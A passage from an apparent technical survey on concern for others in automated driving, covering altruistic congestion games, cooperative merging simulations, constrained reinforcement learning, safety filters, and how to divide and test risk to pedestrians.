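The direct concern for the other player was also tiny. A point on the agent's own final score is worth 0.02 to it, while a point of expected gain for the other player is worth 0.0001, so w is only about 0.005. The blend is therefore unlikely to have made the second agent safer. The angle term is a more plausible cause, since it encourages the two players to take different roles, but it doesn't favour the pedestrian, because the sum is 90° whichever player gives way.

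## Collective and individual payoffs among automated cars and human drivers

Much of the research on concern for others in traffic covers drivers but not pedestrians. Drivers affect each other mostly through delays, which are easy to add up, so game theorists can prove how much concern for others helps or harms traffic as a whole. Other researchers have trained automated cars to make room for human drivers on motorways. Both lines of research find that concern for others often helps the group, sometimes harms it, and tends to leave whoever shows it worse off.

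### Two cars that are too polite

The proofs are about congestion games, in which each driver picks a route of one or more roads and the delay on a road depends on how many drivers use it. In a linear congestion game, every extra driver on a road adds the same amount to the delay of everyone there. The price of stability divides the total delay in the best equilibrium by the lowest possible total, and the price of anarchy does the same for the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that equilibrium has the lowest possible total delay.

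Suppose two cars can each take a short road, which takes 1 minute if one car uses it and 2 minutes if both do, or a bypass that always takes 2.5 minutes. Two selfish cars both take the short road, for a total of 4 minutes. The lowest possible total is 3.5 minutes, with one car on each road. A car that gives both cars' travel times equal weight moves to the bypass, because this adds half a minute to its own trip and saves the other car a full minute.

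Bilò (2013), in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, studies drivers who minimise

(1 − w) × own delay + w × sum of all other drivers' delays

This formula adds up the other drivers' delays instead of averaging them, so w = 1/2 gives every driver's delay equal weight, however many drivers there are. With thirteen road users, this is equivalent to w = 12/13 in the averaged formula used earlier for the twelve pedestrians and the car.

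At w = 1/2, everybody's blended cost is half the total delay. When the total delay is as low as possible, no driver can reduce it further, so the best arrangement of traffic is an equilibrium and the price of stability is 1. Other arrangements can also be equilibria if improving them requires two drivers to move at once.

In a small example, car 1's direct road is A and car 2's is B, and the travel time on each road, in minutes, equals the number of cars on it. Each car can also detour along the other car's direct road and then a private lane that takes another 1.5 minutes.

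| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go direct | 1 min | 1 min | 2 min |
| Both take the detour | 2.5 min | 2.5 min | 5 min |
| Car 1 goes direct, car 2 takes the detour | 2 min | 3.5 min | 5.5 min |

Suppose both cars start on their detours. A selfish car 1 switches to road A and saves half a minute. This lengthens car 2's trip to 3.5 minutes, so car 2 switches to road B, and both trips then take one minute. With equal weights, car 1 stays on its detour, because switching would save it half a minute but add a full minute to car 2's trip. Car 2 stays for the same reason, so both trips take 2.5 times as long as necessary. If the private lanes took 2 minutes, the ratio would be 3, the highest that equal weights can produce in any linear congestion game.

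Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) explain the general pattern the same way in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*. One driver's switch can affect many others, so an altruist rejects some switches that a selfish driver would make. As a result, more arrangements are stable, including bad ones.

The trap can't occur in symmetric load balancing, where every route is a single road and everyone can use every road. Whenever the total delay is above its minimum, moving one car from some overloaded road to another reduces it, and a driver with equal weights will make that move. All equilibria without randomising are therefore optimal. Each figure in the table is the worst ratio possible in any game of that kind. The figures are calculated from the formulas in Bilò's paper, which credits those for the worst equilibria to earlier work by Caragiannis and colleagues.

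| w | Best equilibrium, any linear game | Worst equilibrium, any linear game | Worst equilibrium, symmetric load balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 2.50 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.32 | 2.71 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.73 | 5.00 | 1.50 |

In symmetric load balancing, concern for others gives a better guarantee than selfishness up to w = 0.7. All three ratios grow without limit as w approaches 1, because a driver who ignores their own delay would accept an hour's detour to save someone else one second.

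Whether equal weights help in the general case depends on which equilibrium traffic reaches. Going from w = 0 to w = 1/2 lowers the best-case ratio by 0.58 but raises the worst-case ratio by 0.5. The change should suit a designer who can steer training towards good outcomes, but it is riskier for one who trains once and accepts the result.

Bilò also allows drivers to care about some people and not others. The remedy for dilution discussed earlier is similarly selective, since the car's reward includes only the pedestrian it is about to affect. If drivers never care more about anyone else than about themselves, the worst equilibrium can be up to 17/3, or about 5.7, times as slow as the best arrangement, nearly twice the limit for drivers who count everyone equally. If concern is also one-sided, so that one driver cares about another who doesn't care back, there may be no equilibrium without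 randomising, as Bilò shows with a three-driver game. Learning agents in such a game could keep changing routes forever. Selective concern therefore loses some of the guarantees that equal concern provides, although these games are worst cases and a crossing with one car is much simpler.

### Half the weight or half the cars

A manufacturer can make its own cars considerate but not everyone else's, so "half altruistic" can mean either that every driver has a moderate weight or that half the drivers are altruists and the other half are selfish. In this literature, "fully altruistic" usually describes a driver who minimises everyone's total delay, including their own, which is w = 1/2 in Bilò's formula, not w = 1.

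Chen and colleagues show that in symmetric load balancing, if every driver has w = 1/3, the midpoint of their scale between selfish and fully altruistic, the worst equilibrium is at most 14% slower than the best arrangement. If half the drivers are fully altruistic and half are selfish, it is at most 20% slower. Both limits are lower than the 33% when all drivers are selfish, so how the altruism is spread makes little difference here.

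On other road networks it can matter a lot. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, models traffic as a continuous flow of drivers, each too small to affect congestion alone. Brown's main example has three parallel roads, and the altruists cannot use the third. The version below scales the example to 100 cars and slightly shortens the slowest road to avoid a tie.

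| | Road 1: always 19 min | Road 2: 0.2 min per car | Road 3: always 10 min | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 cars selfish | 0 cars | 50 cars | 50 cars | 10 min |
| 50 altruistic, 50 selfish | 50 altruistic | 50 selfish | 0 cars | 14.5 min |

When everyone is selfish, the 50 cars that can't use road 3 take road 2, and all trips last 10 minutes. If the drivers of those 50 cars are altruistic instead, each counts their own 10 minutes on road 2 plus 0.2 minutes for each other car there, about 20 minutes in total. Road 1 takes 19 minutes, so the altruists switch to it. Selfish drivers from road 3 then move to road 2 until it takes 10 minutes again. The altruists' trips are now nine minutes longer, and no one's trip is shorter.

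Brown proves that this is close to the worst that can happen with linear delays. The result covers networks made by joining roads end to end or side by side, and compares mixed traffic with the same traffic when everyone is selfish. If delays grow with at most the p-th power of traffic, the total can rise by a factor of up to

1 + p × (share of altruists or share of selfish drivers, whichever is smaller)

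With linear delays (p = 1) and an even split, that is 1.5. Selfish traffic in the same networks is at most 1.33 times as slow as the best arrangement, so partial altruism can do more harm than the selfishness it was meant to fix. With p = 4, the total can triple. The possible harm shrinks as either group becomes small. With linear delays and 10% altruists, it is at most 10%.

In these networks, selfish drivers as a group never lose time when others become altruistic, so the altruists bear any increase in total travel time.

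Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, prove when this can't happen. In the same kind of network, replacing selfish drivers with altruists never raises the total delay under two conditions:

- Altruists and selfish drivers can use the same routes.
- Drivers may combine connecting roads freely, with no forbidden combinations.

Brown's example breaks the first condition. If the altruists could use road 3, they would take it and the average would return to 10 minutes. Hill and Brown give another example for the second condition, in which banning one combination of roads makes the total rise from 4 to 5 when half the traffic becomes altruistic.

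Real streets often violate both conditions, because they have bus lanes, turn restrictions and roads where an operator hasn't approved its automated cars. The guarantee also covers only the total travel time. The selfish drivers' travel time falls or stays the same as altruists join, but an altruist may still take longer, as the car on the 2.5-minute bypass did. A buyer could reasonably object to a car that lengthens their own trip to shorten other people's.

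### Letting a driver merge

The theorems are about choosing a route. The closest evidence on choices made in seconds comes from simulated motorway merging. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) trained four automated cars to drive among about 20 simulated human drivers while another vehicle tried to join from a ramp. The simulated drivers followed standard formulas for keeping a distance and changing lanes. The researchers set up the scene so that no car could open a gap alone. One automated car had to hold back the traffic behind it while the others sped up.

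The reward uses two angles:

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × (sin θ × other automated cars' rewards + cos θ × human drivers' rewards)

The first angle, φ, is the social value angle described earlier. The second, θ, divides the weight given to others between automated cars and human drivers. At 45° both groups count equally, and at 90° human drivers don't count at all. A car's own reward rises with speed and distance travelled and falls with jerky driving. A human driver's reward is based on measures such as speed, and it counts for less the further the driver is from the car. The terms for others also include a bonus for a successful merge.

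A human driver failed to merge in most episodes, both when the automated cars were selfish and when they shared rewards only among themselves. A companion paper, *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021), found that cars with these shared rewards let an automated vehicle merge almost every time. A fleet trained to cooperate only within itself could fail to yield to pedestrians as well as human drivers.

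When the cars were rewarded for the outcomes of both automated cars and human drivers, merging usually worked. The researchers also tested making only one of the four cars altruistic.

| Altruistic automated cars | Merge failed | Crashed | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All four | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

One considerate car achieved very little because of how the researchers designed the scene, so the result doesn't show how many such cars are needed on ordinary roads.

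Nearly all of the crashes are failed merges, so the crash rates are weaker evidence that altruism makes traffic safer than they appear. Vehicles in this simulator can't stop on the motorway or the ramp, and one that fails to merge hits the barrier at the end. Toghi and colleagues reasonably chose this rule to exclude solutions that involve stopping on a motorway. But a pedestrian who isn't let across can stay on the pavement, so the same refusal to yield at a crossing would delay the pedestrian without changing the crash rate.

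The researchers also trained cars at many values of φ between 0° and 90°, and neither extreme worked best. They picked the angle with the lowest average of the crash rate and the failed-merge rate, which are nearly equal here. They did not consider the car's own travel time when choosing, so the angle they picked is the best one for the merging driver, and we can infer little from it about what the considerate cars give up.

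On average, both the automated cars and the human drivers travelled further than they did when the automated cars were selfish. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021) also reports fewer collisions and a longer average distance for all vehicles, using another learning algorithm. This is probably the best evidence in this literature that concern for others can also benefit those who show it. Some of the gain comes from avoiding crashes, though, and an individual vehicle can do worse even when its group's average improves.

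A car that holds back traffic so another vehicle can merge is the most likely to lose out. In the companion paper, a car whose reward gave strong weight to human drivers slowed down and blocked the traffic behind it until the other vehicle had merged safely, so it covered less distance. A car that gave human drivers less weight braked briefly, then sped up and passed the merging vehicle. Both cars let the vehicle in, but the stronger weight gave the merging driver a wider margin and delayed the automated car.

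The merge bonus makes the weights hard to interpret. Toghi and colleagues acknowledge that it has about ten times the effect of the other terms and dominates training. Raising φ therefore mostly raises the value of one successful merge, which counts much more than everyone else's welfare. Crosato and colleagues' cars had a similar incentive, because they received the pedestrian's part of the reward only while someone was crossing.

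The choice of network also mattered a great deal. The companion paper compared four network designs on test scenes that varied much more than the training scenes, and their crash rates ranged from 4.8% to 78.9%. A comparison of altruistic and selfish cars could easily come out differently with another network.

*RACE-SM* (2024) gives the social value angle to the merging car instead. The selfish setting produced the most conflicts, and a middle setting worked best in medium traffic. The selfish car collided only once, but collision counts alone would understate the danger. It also had many near misses, mostly because it pulled in front of faster vehicles.

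### Learning to rely on other people's courtesy

How much an altruistic car helps also depends on how the people around it drive. In *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) distinguish selfishness (whose interests a driver counts) from aggressiveness (how they drive). For example, a selfish driver can be very cautious to protect themselves.

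*Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022) compares altruistic cars with selfish ones among simulated human drivers of varying aggressiveness. Aggressive drivers follow half a second behind the car ahead and will cut in even if the driver behind has to brake very hard. Conservative drivers leave three seconds and cut in only if the driver behind can brake gently. Altruism improved both the crash rate and the distance travelled, and the improvement was larger when the human drivers were more aggressive.

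The experiment doesn't separate aggressiveness from selfishness, however. The lane-changing formula has a politeness setting for how much weight drivers give to the braking they cause others, which is 0 for aggressive drivers, 0.3 for moderate ones and 1 for conservative ones. The aggressive drivers are therefore also completely selfish, while the conservative ones count others' braking as much as their own. A safer reading of the result is that considerate automated cars matter most where nobody else is considerate and add little where people already make room.

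The researchers then trained cars in one kind of traffic and tested them in another, using merging and exiting scenarios, each with aggressive, moderate, conservative or mixed drivers. Cars trained among conservative drivers and tested among aggressive ones did worst. Valiente and colleagues think this is because conservative drivers make room for a merging vehicle without the cars' help, so the cars learned to rely on them to do it. Training with moderate or mixed drivers worked best overall.

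The same could happen to a car co-trained with pedestrians who always wait, although Aryan and colleagues' car showed little sign of it. An easy remedy is to mix careful and careless pedestrians in the same training run. The merging results support this over training only with the most reckless pedestrians.

### When the loss is more than time

The limits of 1 and 3 don't apply to a crossing. They are based on the assumptions that everyone on a road suffers the same delay and that each extra car adds the same amount to it. A collision violates both assumptions because it is sudden and harms the pedestrian far more than the car.

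The measures also don't capture who waits, which is the main question at a crossing, because the two stable outcomes of the crossing game have the same total payoff and differ only in that respect. This may not matter much for two drivers who meet every morning, because the one who waits today may go first tomorrow. But it matters for a pedestrian who always has to wait, and saved time can't make up for being hit.

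Adding injuries to the total doesn't solve this by itself. The designs compared earlier set the collision penalty equal to 80 to 600 seconds of delay. If a city scored traffic at those rates, saving 100 drivers between 0.8 and 6 seconds each would offset one collision with a pedestrian. A blended reward that adds up many drivers' delays can allow this trade without anyone noticing, even though few people would defend it openly.

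Brown's result suggests a danger to pedestrians. Its altruists left space that selfish drivers then filled, so their sacrifice was wasted. On a street with two lanes in the same direction, a considerate automated car may stop for a pedestrian, who then walks into the path of a human driver passing in the next lane. If the automated car had kept going, the pedestrian would probably have stayed on the kerb. This could not happen in the merging studies, which include no pedestrians, or in Aryan and colleagues' town, where the only car is the automated one. Testing for it would require simulating a street with both automated cars and human drivers, and counting pedestrian injuries caused by every vehicle, including the ones the designer doesn't control.

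## Protecting the pedestrian with limits instead of weights

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain for one side makes up for any loss to the other. If the car saves time by putting the pedestrian at risk of injury, the weight sets how much risk each saved second can offset. The designer can reduce that amount by giving the pedestrian's reward more weight, but any weight below 1 still allows the car to trade some risk for time.

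### The price of three seconds

Suppose a car can save three seconds by passing someone in the road without slowing down, and the pedestrian gains nothing from this. As in the crossing game, a collision costs the pedestrian 100 and the car 20, and each second of delay costs the car 1. The blended reward favours driving on if

(1 − w) × 3 > chance of a collision × [(1 − w) × 20 + w × 100]

| w | Value of three seconds | Cost of a collision | Highest chance the car accepts |
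|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 20 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60 | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 92 | 0.33% |

Even at w = 0.9, a thousand cars that each accept a 0.3% chance save 50 minutes between them and hit about three people.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculates how many kilometres a car must drive per collision for its reward function to score driving above standing still. In one example with 1 km trips, the two score equally when the car completes one trip for every three that end in a crash halfway, or one collision every 0.83 km. Aryan and colleagues' equal blend gives 25 for arriving and deducts about 26 for a collision. Ignoring the smaller rewards, the same calculation gives a break-even distance of about 1.5 trip lengths per collision. Their town is only 120 metres across, so driving would score higher than standing still even if the car hit somebody every few hundred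 metres.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) retrained several driving policies with no penalty for hitting pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. One maximised its forward progress and largely ignored the people in its way.

A defender of weights can answer that some trade-off is unavoidable and that a weighted sum at least makes it explicit. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) point out in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that a car that accepts no risk at all freezes, and that speed limits already balance safety against traffic flow.

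In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the European Commission's expert group on driverless vehicles (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) accepts that some crashes will remain but recommends that benefits such as less congestion never count as compensation for an increase in physical harm. The group also recommends that no category of road user be at more risk than from conventional driving, and that each new model or update meet this standard separately. It doesn't accept comfort or efficiency as a reason to break traffic rules. These recommendations allow some risk but set a limit on it, which a reward weight can't do.

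### A cap on collisions

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer defines a cost, such as 1 for each collision, and the algorithm looks for the highest return among policies whose average cost stays below a limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, compares a policy with a return of 90 and a cost of 12 with one that has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning selects the first because its return is higher, but only the second meets a cost limit of 8.

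The usual method subtracts the cost from the return after multiplying it by a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier (unrelated to the λ in the advantage formula). Training adjusts the multiplier as it goes:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured cost − limit), but never below 0

Like a weight, the multiplier λ is an exchange rate between return and risk, but training adjusts it to meet a risk limit that the designer chose. A designer who fixes the weight instead has to accept whatever risk results. If the car's time becomes twice as valuable, a car with a fixed weight takes more risk, whereas under a cap λ rises until the risk is back at the limit.

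*BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method at a simulated intersection where a cyclist runs a red light. The cyclist may rush across, yield, or slow down and then cross anyway. One vehicle drives alongside the car and another follows one metre behind, so the car risks being hit from behind if it brakes for the cyclist. The cyclist and the two other vehicles each have their own limits and critics. Each collision counts as 50, and the limit is an average of 0.1 per episode, which allows an average of one collision in 500 episodes.

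Suppose the car hits the cyclist in 16% of training episodes. The measured cost is 0.16 × 50 = 8. With the study's starting multiplier of 0.001 and step size of 0.035, one update gives

λ = 0.001 + 0.035 × (8 − 0.1) ≈ 0.28

so hitting the cyclist now costs the policy an extra 0.28 × 50 = 14 points. If the collisions then stopped completely, each update would lower λ by only 0.0035, and it would take about 80 updates to undo this one. A multiplier can therefore keep a car overcautious long after it has learned to avoid the danger.

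The table gives results from 100 test episodes per method. BAP-SRL, Lian and colleagues' own version, adjusts how much each limit influences training.

| Method | Collided with cyclist | With rear vehicle | With side vehicle | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limits | 36% | 0% | 8% | 14.7 s |
| PPO with standard multipliers | 16% | 6% | 1% | 17.9 s |
| BAP-SRL | 2% | 3% | 4% | 16.9 s |

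The limits helped the cyclist a great deal and delayed the car by two or three seconds. But even the best car hit the cyclist ten times as often as its limit allowed. One reason may be that training included only 20 rounds of updates, which gave the multipliers little time to settle. A cap in the training objective doesn't guarantee that the finished car will stay within it, so the designer still has to check.

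The cap also applies to average risk. A car that passes 99 open crossings with no risk and one blind crossing with a 10% risk has an average risk of 0.1%, but the person at the blind crossing bears all of it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single multiplier is unsuited to limits that must hold in every situation. A network can instead output a separate multiplier for each situation. According to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a multiplier of zero means the situation is safe, a positive finite value means the car is right at the limit, and an infinite value means no action can satisfy the limit.

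Geisslinger and colleagues apply a limit to each manoeuvre instead. Their planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user. It rejects any path above a maximum acceptable risk if a safer one exists, so the car stays behind a cyclist when overtaking would be too dangerous. If every path exceeds the maximum, the planner chooses among them by risk alone, ignoring speed and comfort. The researchers leave it to society to set the maximum.

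Caps can make a car too cautious, because a car can avoid hitting anyone by staying parked. The critic that predicts costs often makes this worse. Some designers deliberately make it overestimate danger, and *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can make every action look about equally dangerous, leaving the policy little to learn from. The paper's remedy is to add caution mainly where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. On a benchmark where a simulated car presses buttons among hazards, an ordinary cost critic reduced the return from 7.5 to 2.5 and the cost from 10.3 to 4.0. The new critic kept the return at 7.7 but only reduced the cost to 6.3, above what appears to be a limit of 5, so the car recovered its performance partly by exceeding the limit.

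In co-training, collisions can also fall below the car's limit because the pedestrians learn to stay on the kerb. λ then drops to zero, and the car has no further reason to slow down. A designer could prevent this by also limiting how long pedestrians wait, or by measuring the car's collisions with pedestrians who don't wait.

### Giving vulnerable people more weight

A designer who keeps the weighted sum can still give more weight to the people who are easiest to injure. Lian and colleagues did something similar with limits in BAP-SRL, where each limit has an importance between 0 and 1. The importance depends on how hard the limit has been to meet, how dangerous the situation is now, and a fixed priority that is highest for the cyclist. When the multipliers all equal 1 and there is no unusual danger, the importance is 0.50 for the cyclist, 0.18 for the side vehicle and 0.12 for the rear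 one.

Without the cyclist's extra priority, collisions with the cyclist rose from 2% to 9% and all collisions rose from 9% to 18%. This is encouraging evidence for the extra priority, but the comparison lowered the priorities of the cyclist and the side vehicle to that of the rear vehicle instead of setting all three to a middle value. It therefore reduced the overall emphasis on safety as well as the cyclist's share of it.

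The extra priority may also have corrected a flaw in the study's measure of danger. Besides the penalty for a collision, the car has a running penalty for risky situations, which multiplies the chance of a collision by how much it would change the car's speed. When a 1,500 kg car hits a 90 kg cyclist, the car's speed changes by about 6% of their relative speed and the cyclist's by 94%, so the running penalty barely reflects the danger to the cyclist. Measuring the cyclist's change in speed would fix this more directly than a priority chosen by hand.

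Extra weight is easy to add and needs no new algorithm, but in an ordinary blend it only raises the price of hurting someone.

### Looking after whoever is worst off

The maximin principle, from the philosopher John Rawls, judges an outcome by how the worst-off person fares. It handles waiting poorly when applied to returns, as BAROCCO's experiments and the crossing game showed. Geisslinger and colleagues apply it to physical harm, scoring each path by the greatest harm anyone could suffer on it.

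This protects pedestrians without giving them a special weight. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 7.9 metres per second and the car's by 0.4. The pedestrian is the worst off in practically any such collision.

This version of maximin ignores probability. Suppose harm runs from 0 to 1, and one path has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm of 0.8 while another has a one-in-ten chance of 0.5. A car using maximin would take the second path, although its expected harm is about 60 times higher. A car that followed the principle strictly would hardly ever pass anyone. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore combine it with two other terms, the average risk and the differences in risk between people. The term for differences can improve when the safest person becomes less safe, but the term for average risk counteracts this.

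The researchers compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower with the ethical planner, while the highest risks to the car were similar. But the harm to others in the simulated accidents was about the same with both planners. The researchers attribute this to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

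In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used the same three terms as a cost in reinforcement learning. They trained cars on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, and tested them on 75 others that included pedestrians and cyclists. The table gives the average risk to other road users. Prioritised replay makes training return more often to rare, dangerous moments. The cap is the strictest of the three they tried.

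| How the cost enters training | Cost counts everyone's risk | Cost counts only the car's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted from the reward | 0.158 | 0.164 |
| Cap, without prioritised replay | 0.165 | 0.154 |
| Cap, with prioritised replay | 0.071 | 0.099 |

A car with no such cost scored 0.398, so any of these costs cut the risk to others by more than half. Even a cost that counted only the car's own risk did this, because a car that protects itself also drives more smoothly around other people. The cap did no better than the reward term until the researchers added prioritised replay. With the cap and prioritised replay together, counting everyone gave the lowest risk, and the car's own risk was also lower than in the matching selfish version (0.029 against 0.041). But the spread between results was about as large as the averages. Li and Okhrin also didn't test the worst-off term separately,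 so its contribution is unknown.

In one test scene, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The car with the cap and prioritised replay stayed behind the cyclist, while the others tried to squeeze past. Staying behind must have slowed it down somewhat, but the main results don't include journey times.

### Overriding the policy

A safety filter checks each action before the car carries it out. If the action is unsafe, the filter replaces it with the closest safe one. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a version that learns to predict the cost of an action and finds the smallest change to the action that keeps the cost within a limit. A filter works with a trained policy, whatever rewards or weights produced it.

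Many filters use a control barrier function, a measure h of the safety margin that has to stay above zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the rule

next h ≥ (1 − η) × current h

With η = 0.2, the margin can shrink by at most a fifth per step, so a margin of 0.5 can't fall below 0.4 at the next step.

Suppose a car is driving at 8 metres per second towards a person standing in the road. If it can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 5.3 metres to stop. Let h be the distance to the person minus this stopping distance. When the person is 7.3 metres away, h is 2 metres. The policy's action would hold the car's speed for another tenth of a second, reducing h to 1.2 metres. The rule requires h to be at least 1.6 metres, so the filter makes the car brake at about 3 metres per second squared.

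The choice of h is crucial. If h were just the distance to the person, the rule would let the car hold its speed until it was 4 metres away, too close to stop. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports the same weakness in tests with unsafe driving policies. Filters that applied a condition only to the next step still allowed collisions, even with exact vehicle shapes. Only filters that also kept a backup manoeuvre available prevented all collisions.

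In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a poorly trained policy hit the road boundary between 7 and 29 times on average, depending on the scenario, and never hit it with the filter on. However, the two studies tested collisions with vehicles and road boundaries, not with pedestrians. Unlike a road boundary, a pedestrian can step out 4 metres in front of the car, when h is already −1.3 and no action can prevent a collision.

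To guarantee safety, the filter therefore needs an assumption about where people might go. If anyone on the pavement might step out 2 metres ahead, the car can't exceed about 18 km/h, even if it reacts instantly, and it would have to drive very slowly on a crowded street. If the filter assumes that people stay on the pavement until they start to move, traffic flows, but the guarantee no longer covers a jaywalker who steps out suddenly.

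Limits can also conflict. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) trained a car to copy an expert driver who brakes when a pedestrian suddenly appears. When the only limit was on acceleration, which also restricted braking, the car couldn't brake hard enough and hit pedestrians more often than the expert did. The paper's method ranks the limits so that braking for a pedestrian takes precedence over the limit on acceleration.

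Using a filter during co-training creates two further problems. First, the critic must learn from the action the car took, or it will credit driving on with the safe result when the policy proposes to drive on and the filter brakes. Second, the pedestrians may learn to step out without looking, as Millard-Ball predicted, which would endanger them around any car without a filter.

### Who should bear the remaining risk

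All of these methods leave some risk, and designers disagree about how to divide it. Suppose a manoeuvre raises a passenger's chance of serious injury by 2 in a million and lowers a pedestrian's by 1 in a million. A designer who weights both risks equally would reject it because it would lead to more injuries overall, while one who gives the pedestrian's risk three times the weight would accept it.

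Equal concern is simple and hard to call unfair. It also protects pedestrians more than the equal weights might suggest, because a collision injures them far more than the people in the car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) compared planners that counted the car's own risk, other people's risk, or the average of the two. In 683 simulated scenarios, the car that used the average accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than the selfish car and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The purely altruistic planner had the highest total risk because it greatly increased the danger to the car. However, the scenarios mostly involved other vehicles. A car faces much less risk from a collision with a pedestrian than from one with another vehicle, so altruism should add less to its risk around pedestrians.

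Equal weights can leave very unequal risks in place, which is the case for giving priority to the vulnerable. Bonnefon and colleagues write that cars should adapt to pedestrians and cyclists instead of expecting them to adapt to the dangers of the road. They see giving cyclists more room as correcting an existing inequality, not as valuing cyclists' safety more highly. They would give a group extra protection only if there is evidence that it suffers a high rate of harm for the time it spends on the road and that cars can detect its members reliably. The protection also mustn't raise the harm to any other group above its current level.

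A third position gives less weight to people who cause the danger by breaking traffic rules. If the manoeuvre cut the pedestrian's risk by 3 in a million, a car that weighted everyone's risk equally would accept it. If the pedestrian had crossed on red and their risk counted half, the benefit would shrink to 1.5 in a million and the car would reject it. Geisslinger and colleagues use this kind of discount in their planner, partly to discourage people from stepping out because they know the car will stop. They always keep the discount below 100%, so a rule-breaker's safety still counts. They also assign some responsibility to motor vehicles because of their weight and the danger they bring, which favours the pedestrian.

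As printed, though, the formula divides the total risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the discount. With ten road users nearby, each person's risk has a weight of 0.1, so a discount of 0.5 would turn a rule-breaker's weight into −0.4. The car would then gain from endangering them, which the researchers explicitly want to avoid. To prevent this, the discount must also be divided by ten. The researchers left responsibility out of their 2,000 scenarios because the simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the deterrent effect is untested.

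Geisslinger and colleagues combine all three positions in one planner. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised this approach in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the dispute by noting that some of the principles can directly oppose each other. In Lian and colleagues' example of a cyclist who runs a red light, vulnerability would give the cyclist the highest priority, but responsibility would reduce it. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility is also hard to judge from a car. A pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing an attacker, and the car's sensors are unlikely to reveal which.

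## Testing who bears the risk after training

Rewards, weights and limits only influence what a car learns, so the designer has to test the trained car to find out who bears the remaining risk. A single collision rate isn't enough to show this. The checks below begin with counts from an ordinary test run, then use new partners, new training runs and data from real people.

### Separate counts for the pedestrian and the car

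Collisions can fall because the car drives better or because fewer people cross. Suppose 1,000 simulated pedestrians want to cross. With one car, 900 step out and the car hits 18 of them. With another, only 400 step out and the car hits 10. The second car hits fewer people, but the risk per crossing is higher (2.5% against 2%) and 600 people are still at the kerb instead of 100.

A test report needs at least four numbers for the pedestrians: collisions per crossing started, waiting time, the share of crossings abandoned, and how close the car came. It should also give the car's journey time. Splitting the pedestrians' numbers by walking speed helps too, because a car that handles fast walkers well can still endanger slow ones.

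*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* shows why abandoned crossings need their own column. Its pedestrian has 60 seconds to cross in simulated traffic. The researchers tested it on its training map, on a new map, and on the new map again after some extra training there. The last column below gives collisions as a share of the pedestrians who either got across or had a collision.

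| | Crossed | Didn't cross in time | Collided | Collisions per completed or fatal attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training map | 82.3% | 10.2% | 7.5% | 8.4% |
| New map | 82.1% | 8.4% | 9.5% | 10.4% |
| New map, extra training | 86.3% | 5.5% | 8.2% | 8.7% |

The success rate barely changed on the new map, although more pedestrians collided and fewer stayed behind. The last column is approximate, because some pedestrians who ran out of time had stepped out and retreated. Traffic density affected abandoned crossings much more than collisions, so collision counts alone would miss most of heavy traffic's effect on pedestrians. With each step from light to medium to heavy traffic, the odds of not crossing rose about fifteenfold, while the odds of a collision rose by a factor of 1.4.

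Distance alone can mislead, so Wang and colleagues use a time gap, which is the car's predicted arrival time at the crossing point minus the pedestrian's. If the car is one second away and the pedestrian two, the gap is −1 second. A designer can see who went first from the gap's sign and how narrowly from its size.

### Cross-play with unfamiliar pedestrians

Two agents trained together can look safe because they share a habit that other agents don't have. In an extreme case, using the crossing game from the first section, the pedestrian learns to cross and the car learns to yield in one training run, while in another the pedestrian learns to wait and the car learns to go. Neither pair ever collides, but the pedestrian from the first run collides with the car from the second every time. When the pedestrian from the second run meets the car from the first, each waits for the other.

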